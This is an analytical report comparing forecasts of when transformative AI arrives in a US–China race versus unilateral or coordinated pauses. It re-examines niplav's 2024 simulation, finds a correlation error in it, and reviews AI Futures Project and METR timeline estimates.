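# How long until transformative AI: a US–China race compared with a coordinated pause

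## What is being estimated, and for which scenarios

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The developers closest to building it are in the United States, and Chinese developers are some months behind. When TAI arrives therefore depends partly on technology and partly on whether the two governments let their developers work as fast as possible or agree to pause. Forecasts based on simulations, surveys, economic models and historical comparisons range from next year to the next century.

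This report estimates the date when either the United States or China first reaches transformative AI. It leaves out other countries on the assumption that none of them will overtake both.

The chance that at least one country builds TAI by a given year depends on how correlated the two countries' dates are. Suppose each has a 50% chance of building it by 2035. If the dates were independent, the chance of at least one arrival by then would be 75%. But both dates depend largely on how hard TAI is to build. If that were the only unknown, the two countries would succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay at 50%. The right figure is probably closer to 50% than to 75%, since the two countries use similar methods and learn from each other.

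### Race, unilateral pause, coordinated pause

In the race scenario, American and Chinese developers build more capable AI as fast as they can, with no agreed limit on speed. In a coordinated pause, at least the US and China agree to stop or cap frontier development for a time. In a unilateral pause, one country stops and the other carries on.

"Not racing" can mean either a unilateral or a coordinated pause, though people who argue about racing often treat it as a single alternative. During a unilateral pause, the other country keeps working, so transformative AI can first arrive no later than the date that country would reach it alone. A coordinated pause removes that limit for as long as both sides comply.

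*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives a rough sense of the timescales. Its model measures the time from when the leading country has an AI that automates machine learning engineering to when it has one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The follower's lag is six months, meaning it is where the leader was six months earlier. Its catch-up time is longer, at 12 months, because much of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes.

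Now let the leader halt at the start for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower draws level after a year and moves ahead. The leader then restarts with three more years' growth in computing power and still finishes first, at month 39.6. A halt of 36 months has moved first arrival by only 21.6. Running the same equations forward with a leader that never restarts puts the follower's own finish at about month 48, so no unilateral halt in this model, however long, delays first arrival by more than about 30 months. A five-year coordinated pause from the same starting point would push it past month 60. (Gan offers these inputs as an illustration and not as measurements of either country.)

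"Pause" can mean different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. A cap on computing power alone is weaker. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms continue to produce improvements.

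### What drives the date

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop and run AI, is the input forecasters can count most easily. Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. To measure both on one scale, forecasters convert algorithmic improvements into the extra compute that would have had the same effect, and call the total "effective compute".

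Researchers test ideas for better algorithms by experiment, so they need compute too. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regularly publishes estimates of AI dates, splits their work into coding and "research taste". Taste means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Even if AI writes all the code, a project still has to wait for chips to run its experiments, but AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

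This brings in the input that makes the date so hard to pin down, which is AI that does AI research. Better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. Gan writes the relation compactly:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the leader's total compute, and x is the share used for capability research. F is the current level of capability, and φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI at that level. The exponent ε represents diminishing returns. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research with the same compute is ten times as productive at the end of the 18 months as at the start. The leader therefore needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three for the rest.

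The feedback may not be that strong. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project simulation, some runs went from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stalled until more compute became available. The group also simulated the effect of better research taste alone, without extra compute or better coding. In the median case, each doubling of research speed then took 20% longer than the one before, though in 38% of the runs successive doublings took less time.

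### The milestones and the gaps between them

"As much as the industrial revolution" is a description of consequences, and consequences are hard to date. Forecasters mostly choose something narrower.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| TAI affordable to train | A developer could pay for the compute needed to train a TAI system |
| Automated Coder | AI that fully automates coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that fully automates AI research and makes human researchers obsolete |
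| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The milestone in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on how much compute TAI might need differs from the others because it marks when TAI becomes affordable to train, not when someone trains it. In a race, a developer would presumably train it as soon as it was affordable, so the two dates would nearly coincide. Under a pause, chips would still get cheaper, but nobody would train the system even after it became affordable.

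The other milestones follow one another, and the gaps are large enough to mislead. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's simulation, run with the median inputs of its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, reached the Automated Coder in June 2028. It reached superintelligence a year later. "Mid-2028" and "mid-2029" were thus two descriptions of one run of one model. The length of the gap is also in dispute. Eli Lifland, another co-author, assumes that AI acquires research taste more slowly, and AI Futures Project found that putting his value for that single input into Kokotajlo's run stretches the year to 1.75 years. (The group has since revised its forecasts.)

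Some forecasters doubt that a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead directly to TED-AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027, but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks even this forecast links the two milestones too closely. He writes that people who expect a long wait usually argue that outside factors, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research, delay the step from the first milestone to the second. If they are right, evidence that AI research is speeding up should change the expected date of a Superhuman AI Researcher much more than that of TED-AI.

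Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. People may well keep doing jobs after machines are able to replace them, but 69 years is a long gap, and some of it probably comes from how respondents read the questions.

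People can disagree about whether even a carefully worded milestone has been reached. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company ever faces this choice, so nobody could settle a dispute over whether the point had passed. AI Futures Project conceded the weakness but said the alternatives had all seemed worse.

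### How to read a forecast

A probability distribution shows how likely a forecaster thinks each possible arrival date is. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and the 10th percentile is the date by which they see a 10% chance. Lifland's December 2025 distribution for the Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The 10th percentile is therefore five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it. Distributions for AI dates are often lopsided in this way, so a reader learns little from the median alone.

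The median is also different from the most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers took 2027 for the median forecast, and the authors later added a note explaining that it had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Monte Carlo simulation turns uncertain inputs into a distribution of dates. The forecaster gives each input a range, and a computer then draws a random value from every range and calculates the resulting date, thousands of times. Any judgement that can be expressed as a range can be an input, so the results are only as good as the forecaster's guesses. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the AI Futures Project simulation left out hardware research by AI, and that this research should make very slow progress after the Automated Coder unlikely.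 He therefore had each run draw a maximum time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal chances.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some event occurs, such as the signing of a treaty. One way to make one with a simulation is to discard every run in which the event does not occur. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues did this by keeping only the runs that matched a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI progress.

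A comparison between racing and pausing has to hold the rest of the world fixed and change only the policy. Governments may be most likely to sign a pause when TAI looks frighteningly close. Treaties would then be signed in worlds where TAI would otherwise have come early, so comparing forecasts for worlds with and without a treaty would underestimate how long a pause delays TAI. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

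### Why an ordinary forecast is not a race forecast

Somebody who answers the plain question "when will TAI arrive?" has to allow for the chance that governments step in. If p is the probability of a pause, then for any date t

P(arrival by t) = p × P(by t if pause) + (1 − p) × P(by t if race)

The answer is an average over policies, so if pauses delay arrival, it is later than the date the same person would give for a race. Unilateral pauses and milder slowdowns would each add a term to the average, but the logic is the same.

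The distortion is small when forecasters think a pause is unlikely, and it grows quickly as p, the probability they give to a pause, rises. Unfortunately, they seldom publish p. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, that gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose, purely for illustration, that those forecasters put p at 20%, and that a pause would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 to 10%. The chance in a race is then (0.50 − 0.20 × 0.10) / 0.80, or 60%. If a pause ruled out arrival by 2030, the chance in a race would be 62.5%, the highest possible with p at 20%. With p at 5%, the highest possible is under 53%.

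In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) admitted that earlier AI Futures Project forecasts had been unclear about whether they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. The group's supplementary material had implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. Since then, the group's dates have been conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible".

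That condition is much closer to a race than an average over policies is, but it is not quite the same. Two countries racing at full speed can still lose months to shortages of money, power or building permits, which would make the race date later than the technically feasible one. A single developer with no rival could also, in principle, go as fast as the technology allows. A forecast made on this condition therefore gives a date for a world without a deliberate slowdown, but does not show how much of the speed comes from the rivalry.

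## A 2024 simulation built from one author's estimates

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, the blogger niplav (2024) used a short Monte Carlo simulation to compare a race with its alternatives. Readers debated it at length in the comments. The inputs are niplav's own guesses from July 2024, most of them justified in a sentence or two. Redoing the calculations with the public code reveals an error that makes TAI arrive three years too early in a race.

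niplav wanted to know whether the US does better by racing China or by ceding the race to it, and how likely an international project would have to be before it was worth trying for instead. "Not racing" here means a unilateral pause by the US that never ends. The international project is closer to a coordinated pause, though its members do eventually build TAI.

### Four sets of dates

The simulation draws each date from one of two normal distributions. For the US in a race, there is a 70% chance that the date comes from a distribution with a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, which covers worlds where TAI is fairly near. About two-thirds of the dates drawn from it fall between 2030 and 2040. There is a 30% chance that the date comes from a distribution with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 20 years, which covers worlds where TAI may take decades longer. About two-thirds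 of those dates fall between 2040 and 2080. The other scenarios use the same two distributions, moved to later years.

| Scenario | Narrow curve (70%) | Wide curve (30%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, racing | 2035 ± 5 | 2060 ± 20 | 2037 | 2042.5 |
| China, racing | 2036 ± 5 | 2061 ± 20 | 2038 | 2043.5 |
| China alone | 2040 ± 5 | 2065 ± 20 | 2042 | 2047.5 |
| International consortium | 2055 ± 5 | 2080 ± 20 | 2057 | 2062.5 |

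The American race date is based on Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast, whose median Cotra had moved from 2052 to 2037. niplav defensively chose a mixture that roughly matches the newer median, and mentioned a personal forecast about five years earlier than that. Cotra's forecast is for when training TAI becomes affordable. niplav used it as the arrival date, assuming that a racing US trains TAI as soon as it can.

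In a race, the simulation has China reaching transformative AI a year after the US, because niplav thought China was "only about one" year behind, though niplav gave no measurement to support this. If the US drops out, China takes four years longer than it would in a race. niplav reasoned that without a rival, China would be less reckless and would spend more time on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

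The consortium is a multinational body with the exclusive right to build TAI and no time pressure. niplav guessed that it would take about 20 years longer than a racing US, and asked readers how such a delay should affect the shape of the distribution. When a commenter asked why the consortium was so much slower than China alone, niplav answered that such a body would be very willing to accept large delays for safety.

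The four curves give very different odds for any particular year. By the start of 2040, a racing US has built TAI in 64% of the draws, China alone in 38% and the consortium in fewer than 1%.

Because the simulation moves the whole distribution later, the consortium adds 20 years whether the US would have built TAI in 2030 or in 2075, after safety researchers had already had half a century to prepare. A consortium waiting for safety research to catch up would presumably add fewer years in the second case. niplav also gives wide ranges for the date of TAI but none for the effects of policy, which are at least as hard to guess.

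The curves also extend into the past, with about 2% of the probability for the American race date falling before 2024. niplav knew this but disliked the look of clipped distributions, and the software could not yet truncate them properly. By December 2026, about 5% of the probability was in the past. Discarding that 5% and rescaling the rest moves the median only from 2037.1 to 2037.6.

The reported means also contain an error. niplav gives a mean of about 2044 for the American race date, but the mixture's mean is 0.7 × 2035 + 0.3 × 2060 = 2042.5. With a million draws, the sampling error is about a week, too small to explain the difference. The reported mean for China is 2043, a year earlier than the American one, even though the simulation has China running a year late. niplav noticed this and wrote "Skill issue, probably." The reported medians are correct.

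### Why the US wins only 53% of the races

The simulation draws an American date and a Chinese date separately and compares them to find the winner, repeating this race 100,000 times. The US wins only about 53% of the races, despite its one-year lead.

The reason is that the two draws are independent. One country's date can come from the narrow curve while the other's comes from the wide one. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normally distributed, with a mean equal to the difference between their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. When both dates come from the narrow curve, China is on average one year later, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 years. The one-year lead is small relative to that spread, so the US is first in only 55.6% of these runs. The same calculation works for the other combinations.

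| American date | Chinese date | Share of runs | China later by, on average | US first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 49% | 1 year | 55.6% |
| Narrow | Wide | 21% | 26 years | 89.6% |
| Wide | Narrow | 21% | −24 years | 12.2% |
| Wide | Wide | 9% | 1 year | 51.4% |

Weighting each result by its share of the runs gives

P(US first) = 0.49 × 0.556 + 0.21 × 0.896 + 0.21 × 0.122 + 0.09 × 0.514 ≈ 0.533

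The average gap between the two countries, whichever of them is ahead, comes out at about 16 years. It was supposed to be one.

niplav partly saw the problem. The width of the distribution reflects uncertainty about what kind of world this is, for example whether TAI needs as much computation as evolution did or only as much as the development of a single brain. Independent draws allow TAI to be easy in America and hard in China within a single run, and in 42% of the runs the two countries do draw from different curves. niplav warned that this would make the gap larger than a real lead, had not found an easy way to fix it, and thought it might affect the outcome slightly.

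The effect on the date of first arrival is considerable. With independent draws, the chance that neither country has built TAI by the start of 2034 is 0.676 × 0.732 = 0.495, so at least one has built it in just over half of the runs. This puts the median first arrival at about 2034, three years before the American median and four before the Chinese one. The three-year difference arises because each run takes the earlier of two separate guesses about how hard TAI is, not because of racing. By 2040, at least one country has built TAI in 85% of the runs, compared with 64% for the US alone.

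One commenter proposed drawing the US date once and adding a lag to get the Chinese date. The lag would be normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of one year. The US then arrives first whenever the lag is positive, which happens in 84% of runs. The median first arrival returns to 2037, because China seldom arrives first and is only slightly ahead when it does.

This also changes how long the alternatives delay TAI. With independent draws, leaving TAI development to China delays the median first arrival by eight years, from 2034 to 2042. With a shared date, the delay is five years, one because China lags and four because it is more cautious. For the consortium, the delay shrinks from 23 years to 20.

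The author agreed in the comments that the proposal was a much better way to model the situation, and later reported having made the Chinese date depend on the American one without any perceptible change in the values. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic, because the lag would need a standard deviation of about 12 years for the US to win 53% of the time with an average lag of one year. A likelier explanation, though only a guess, is that the revised code defined China's date as the American distribution plus a lag, but then sampled the two countries separately. China's date would then have been based on a new draw of the American date, so the two countries' dates would still have been independent.

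### What the correction does to the verdict

In this simulation, the dates affect the choice between racing and not racing only by determining who reaches TAI first. niplav scores outcomes on a scale where extinction is 0 and TAI built by the consortium without a catastrophe averages 1. Each outcome's expected value is its average score multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Score without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected value |
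|---|---|---|---|
| US first in a race | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |
| China first in a race | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
| China alone | 0.85 | 15% | 0.7225 |
| Consortium | 1.00 | 2% | 0.98 |

A race in which the US wins 53.3% of the time is worth 0.533 × 0.855 + 0.467 × 0.64, or about 0.755, which agrees with the 0.754 that niplav got from the simulation. Leaving TAI to China is worth 0.7225, so racing is better by about 0.03. If the US is first in 84% of the races, the value of racing rises to 0.821 and the margin triples. On the author's own estimates, racing is better even without the independence error, which made its advantage look smaller.

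The comparison with the consortium changes more. niplav assumes that if the US tries for a consortium and fails, China builds TAI alone. An attempt with probability p of success then matches a race when

p × 0.98 + (1 − p) × 0.7225 = value of a race

niplav tested two probabilities. At 10%, the attempt was worth 0.748 and lost to the race, and at 20% it was worth 0.774 and won. The break-even point, which the post did not calculate, lies between 12% and 13%. With a shared date it is 38%, so an attempt with a 20% chance of success loses to racing. One of the two characters in the dialogue that makes up the post considers 10% believable and 20% too high, so 38% would hardly have won him over.

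The size of the correction depends on how much noise there is in China's lag.

| How the simulation draws the dates | US first | Median first arrival | Value of a race | Break-even chance of a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 53% | 2034 | 0.755 | 12% |
| Shared date, lag of 1 ± 2 years | 69% | 2037 | 0.789 | 26% |
| Shared date, lag of 1 ± 1 years | 84% | 2037 | 0.821 | 38% |
| Shared date, US always first | 100% | 2037 | 0.855 | 51% |

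The median barely changes across the last three rows, while the break-even chance doubles. A rough estimate of the lag is therefore enough to forecast when TAI arrives, as long as the two dates move together, but deciding whether to race requires a more precise one.

The arrival date of TAI does not affect these values. The consortium's expected value would be 0.98 whether it took five extra years or fifty, because niplav entered its lower risk as a separate number instead of deriving it from the extra time. The same is true of China's four years. niplav noted that people would have a few more years of life before TAI without a race, but left this out of the totals because whether it is good depends on how life after TAI compares with life before it.

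The consortium's median of 2057 applies only if the consortium forms. Trying to form one, with a 20% chance of success and China alone as the fallback, gives a median between 2044 and 2045, because the consortium never forms in four out of five runs.

### What readers disputed

An advocate of an international project objected to the fallback itself. This commenter argued that campaigning for such a project does not commit a country to stand still while its rival refuses to sign, and that showing a willingness to do so might embolden the rival to compete. Another reader thought that most people who say they favour a pause would want the US to resume if China declined to cooperate.

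If failure leads back to a race, the break-even point disappears. A consortium is worth 0.98 and a race 0.755 or 0.821, so any chance of a consortium improves on racing, provided that the attempt does no harm. The median date for an attempt with a 20% chance of success also becomes earlier, falling a little before 2040. The author replied that the analysis was aimed at people who favour stopping unilaterally, not at this position, and suggested a different model with four outcomes: both countries join and keep their word, China secretly defects, the US secretly defects, or they fail to agree and race. That model would also have improved the date estimates, because none of the runs behind the 2057 median include a member cheating.

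One commenter in the thread did not accept a return to racing as the fallback. They would ideally have the US refrain from building TAI, say so openly, and threaten conventional escalation if China went ahead, though they admitted this seemed politically unlikely. This scenario would need its own estimate of when TAI would arrive, since China would be neither racing nor working undisturbed.

As a reader noticed, the list of scenarios also gives no date for a US that carries on without racing. The author replied that the analysis takes the American point of view and that the US can mainly influence its own actions. This explains why the simulation has no scenario in which only China holds back, but not why it leaves out an American slowdown, which the US could choose. The author added that a US working at its own pace would be much faster than the consortium because it would be less concerned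 with safety and less bureaucratic, which suggests a median somewhere between 2037 and 2057.

One commenter also complained that China's speed in the simulation does not respond to America's. The commenter argued that when one side in a race speeds up, so does the other, and that if the US slowed down, there would be a good chance of China slowing down too. The simulation includes such a response only if the US drops out completely, in which case China takes four more years. It has no rule for what China does if the US merely slows down. The author conceded the point and described two missing cases. In one, the US moves more slowly but still has a better than even chance of arriving first. In the other, the US slows down so much that China does too. The commenter suggested entering two separate probabilities of an American win, one with racing and one without.

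The four years are the simulation's only estimate of how much competition speeds up a country, and they rest entirely on the guess that China would be more careful alone. In Gan's model, the follower also takes longer alone, but partly because it no longer gets the leader's ideas. In niplav's simulation, Chinese developers lose nothing when the Americans stop publishing and building. If working alone would both make China more careful and deprive it of American ideas, it would take longer than either model suggests.

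The longest argument in the comments was about game theory. One reader wrote that if the US and China both think the world is better off when AI develops slowly, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. An American analyst who treats China's behaviour as given will therefore recommend racing, and an analyst in Beijing who reasons the same way will too.

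Other commenters replied that countries act repeatedly and can respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, though how much easier is disputed. In a game with a known last round, both players have a reason to defect in that round. Neither can then be rewarded for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Cooperation can survive if the players never know which round is the last and the chance of another round stays high enough throughout. One participant doubted that real governments reason backwards like this, and thought racing might not be the US's best reply if it expected China to answer cooperation with cooperation.

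The author acknowledged that the simulation leaves out game theory and regretted not knowing how to quantify it, adding that small changes in the payoffs can drastically change the predicted behaviour. Adding game theory would mostly affect the probability of each scenario. It would not change the date of TAI in a race or under a consortium that has already formed, but it could greatly change a forecast that averages over the scenarios.

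Two readers questioned the lead. One expected a hardware shortage to delay Chinese developers by additional years, unless TAI was possible at close to the scale of 2024. The other argued that a country with a large lead should use it to reduce risk rather than go as fast as possible. The author thought that the answer could reverse with shorter timelines and a wider gap. In the simulation as it stands, widening the gap would only make racing look better, up to the 51% in the table above, because a large lead brings more American wins but no extra safety. Letting the leader use its lead for safety would change both the risk and the date. A US three years ahead could use two of those years on safety and still finish first, but the race date would then no longer be the earliest technically feasible one.

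Another reader rejected the whole exercise as false precision. They argued that so many parameters were arbitrary, and so many distributions normal only because the author had assumed it, that ranking the outcomes would have been just as informative. The author replied that a ranking is not enough to choose an action, because the choice also depends on how probable each outcome is. The author added that trying harder to estimate something should not, on average, make the estimate worse.

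The objection is partly right. The 20% in the post's summary is just the higher of the two values niplav tried, although it looks like a finding. Changing one assumption, which few readers would have noticed, moves the true threshold from 12% to 38%. But if the post had only ranked the outcomes, readers would have had no threshold to check and no hint that the US was losing almost half of its races. The arithmetic made the mistake visible, but the four years and the 20 years are still guesses.

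The commenter who complained about China's speed had built a similar model a few weeks earlier and reached the opposite conclusion, that racing was bad. They had to contort the parameters to reverse that result, but they had spent less than an hour on the model and warned that it might contain unfair assumptions. The commenter and niplav disagreed mainly about risk. niplav put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if China built TAI without a race and 10% if the US won a race, whereas the commenter thought the first case was less risky than the second. Lowering niplav's 15% to 10% raises the value of leaving TAI to China to 0.765, which is higher than the value of a race with independent draws (0.755) but lower than that of a race with a shared date (0.821).

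The post's risk figures were also meant to suit a typical reader and were not the author's own. In the comments, the author put the risk of catastrophe at about 60%, mostly from race scenarios, and at about 45% if there was no race. If the risk in a race is 60%, a race that the US is certain to win is worth 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, while leaving TAI to China is worth 0.85 × 0.55, or about 0.47. With those numbers, no correction to the dates could make racing the better choice.

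## Forecasts of arrival with no agreed slowdown

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the basis of niplav's American race date, uses an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to derive several guesses at how much it would take to train TAI. The lowest guess corresponds to one person's lifetime of learning and the highest to the whole of evolution. Cotra then worked out when a developer could afford each amount, assuming that chips get cheaper, budgets grow and better algorithms halve the required computation every two or three years.

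This method makes little use of what existing AI can do, so a new system gives forecasters who use it little reason to update. It also assumes that algorithms improve steadily, although AI now helps to improve them. Most newer forecasts start from the measured performance of AI systems and try to model AI's contribution to better algorithms.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The AI Futures Model originally based its dates on "time horizons". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then finds an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised estimates, the horizons of more recent systems double about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

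To get a date, a forecaster also needs to assume a horizon at which AI could take over all coding. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour and needs to do tasks that take three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That is 12.6 doublings, which take 69 months at 5.5 months each. The one-hour starting point is an illustration, but 5.5 months and three years were Kokotajlo's median assumptions until April 2026, when he cut them to four months and one year. With those values the wait is 44 months, and the faster doubling accounts for 19 months of the 25-month reduction.

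This arithmetic assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one took 10% less time than the one before, the total would fall from 44 months to 27, and if each took 10% more, it would rise to 74. With doublings that keep getting faster at that rate, all future doublings together would take only 40 months, so even a far stricter requirement would delay the date by at most about 13 months.

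METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, is harder to understand than a simpler model and easier to fit too closely to past data. It singles out the "doubling difficulty growth factor", a parameter whose value nobody knows, because changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's alternative model has eight parameters and extrapolates current growth in compute and algorithms. In its median run, AI automates more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032.

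Forecasts also depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, so two forecasters who agree about the trend can still differ by well over a year because they measured different tasks.

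### How the simulation speeds up research

Time horizons help to set the date of the Automated Coder, but the simulation also has to calculate how AI changes the pace on the way there and afterwards. It repeats a loop:

1. The leading developer's effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do. Adding the human programmers gives the total coding labour.
2. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the developer can run. Neither can fully replace the other.
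3. Research taste determines how much the developer learns from each experiment.
4. The lessons make AI software more efficient, but each further gain is harder to find.
5. More efficient software, combined with more training compute, raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Before the Automated Coder arrives, most of the acceleration comes from coding. After that, the acceleration depends mainly on research taste, which AI acquires faster in Kokotajlo's runs than in Lifland's. In August 2026, both assumed that the best researchers learn four times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher does.

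A change made that month slows the loop down. Earlier versions let a better algorithm improve the AI at once, whereas a real developer first has to train a new system with it. Lifland and colleagues built this training time into the simulation, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. (A mistake of this kind biases every run in the same direction, so drawing more random values for the inputs cannot reveal it.)

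### The forecasts from December to August

The December 2025 version replaced the model behind *AI 2027* and moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

In April Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. METR had published a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to that trend. Kokotajlo relaxed the three-year requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project also gave some weight to the popularity of coding agents, and a little to researchers at AI companies who privately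 stood by their early forecasts.

The August update came more from better methods than from new events. Lifland and colleagues wanted to depend less on time horizons, so they added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and extends the trend to that amount.

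The method they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The full simulation is faster, partly because the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the coding.

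The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic, a leading American developer, surveyed its employees in April, and their answers averaged an uplift of 4. An earlier METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting the same calculation from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

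The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Halstead, for instance, cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the simulation's 70% to 60%. These were the final dates in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
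| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought the Automated Coder might be only months away, but they disagreed about what happens if it is not. Lifland in particular allowed for a shortage of training data and unnoticed mistakes in the model.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, revenue and uplift led to nearly the same date. His fourth check was *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

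The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three extrapolations. The August post says its authors may have unknowingly favoured inputs that fit their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. All the forecast dates were outdated within three months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions multiply, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

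In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI contribution that large by November. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts within days. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had put the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. Now all of the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. To get there they used several methods:

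| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with an AI contribution of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

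The earliest date is the least convincing, because filtering Kokotajlo's runs in this way discards more than 96% of them and forecasts from the few that remain. When something happens that a model considered this unlikely, the model may be wrong, and so may its surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried keeping only the runs in which AI had contributed a factor of 1.2 in May, which gave a later date. The other four methods don't use this filtering, but three of them rely largely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is no more independent than the agreement in August.

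METR's estimate is uncertain. Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' systems lowered the estimate to 1.4. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's own contribution is only a factor of 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty.

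*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same findings to reach an even earlier date, with a naive extrapolation giving superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Six years earlier, Cotra had published a median in the 2050s for when a developer would merely be able to afford TAI.

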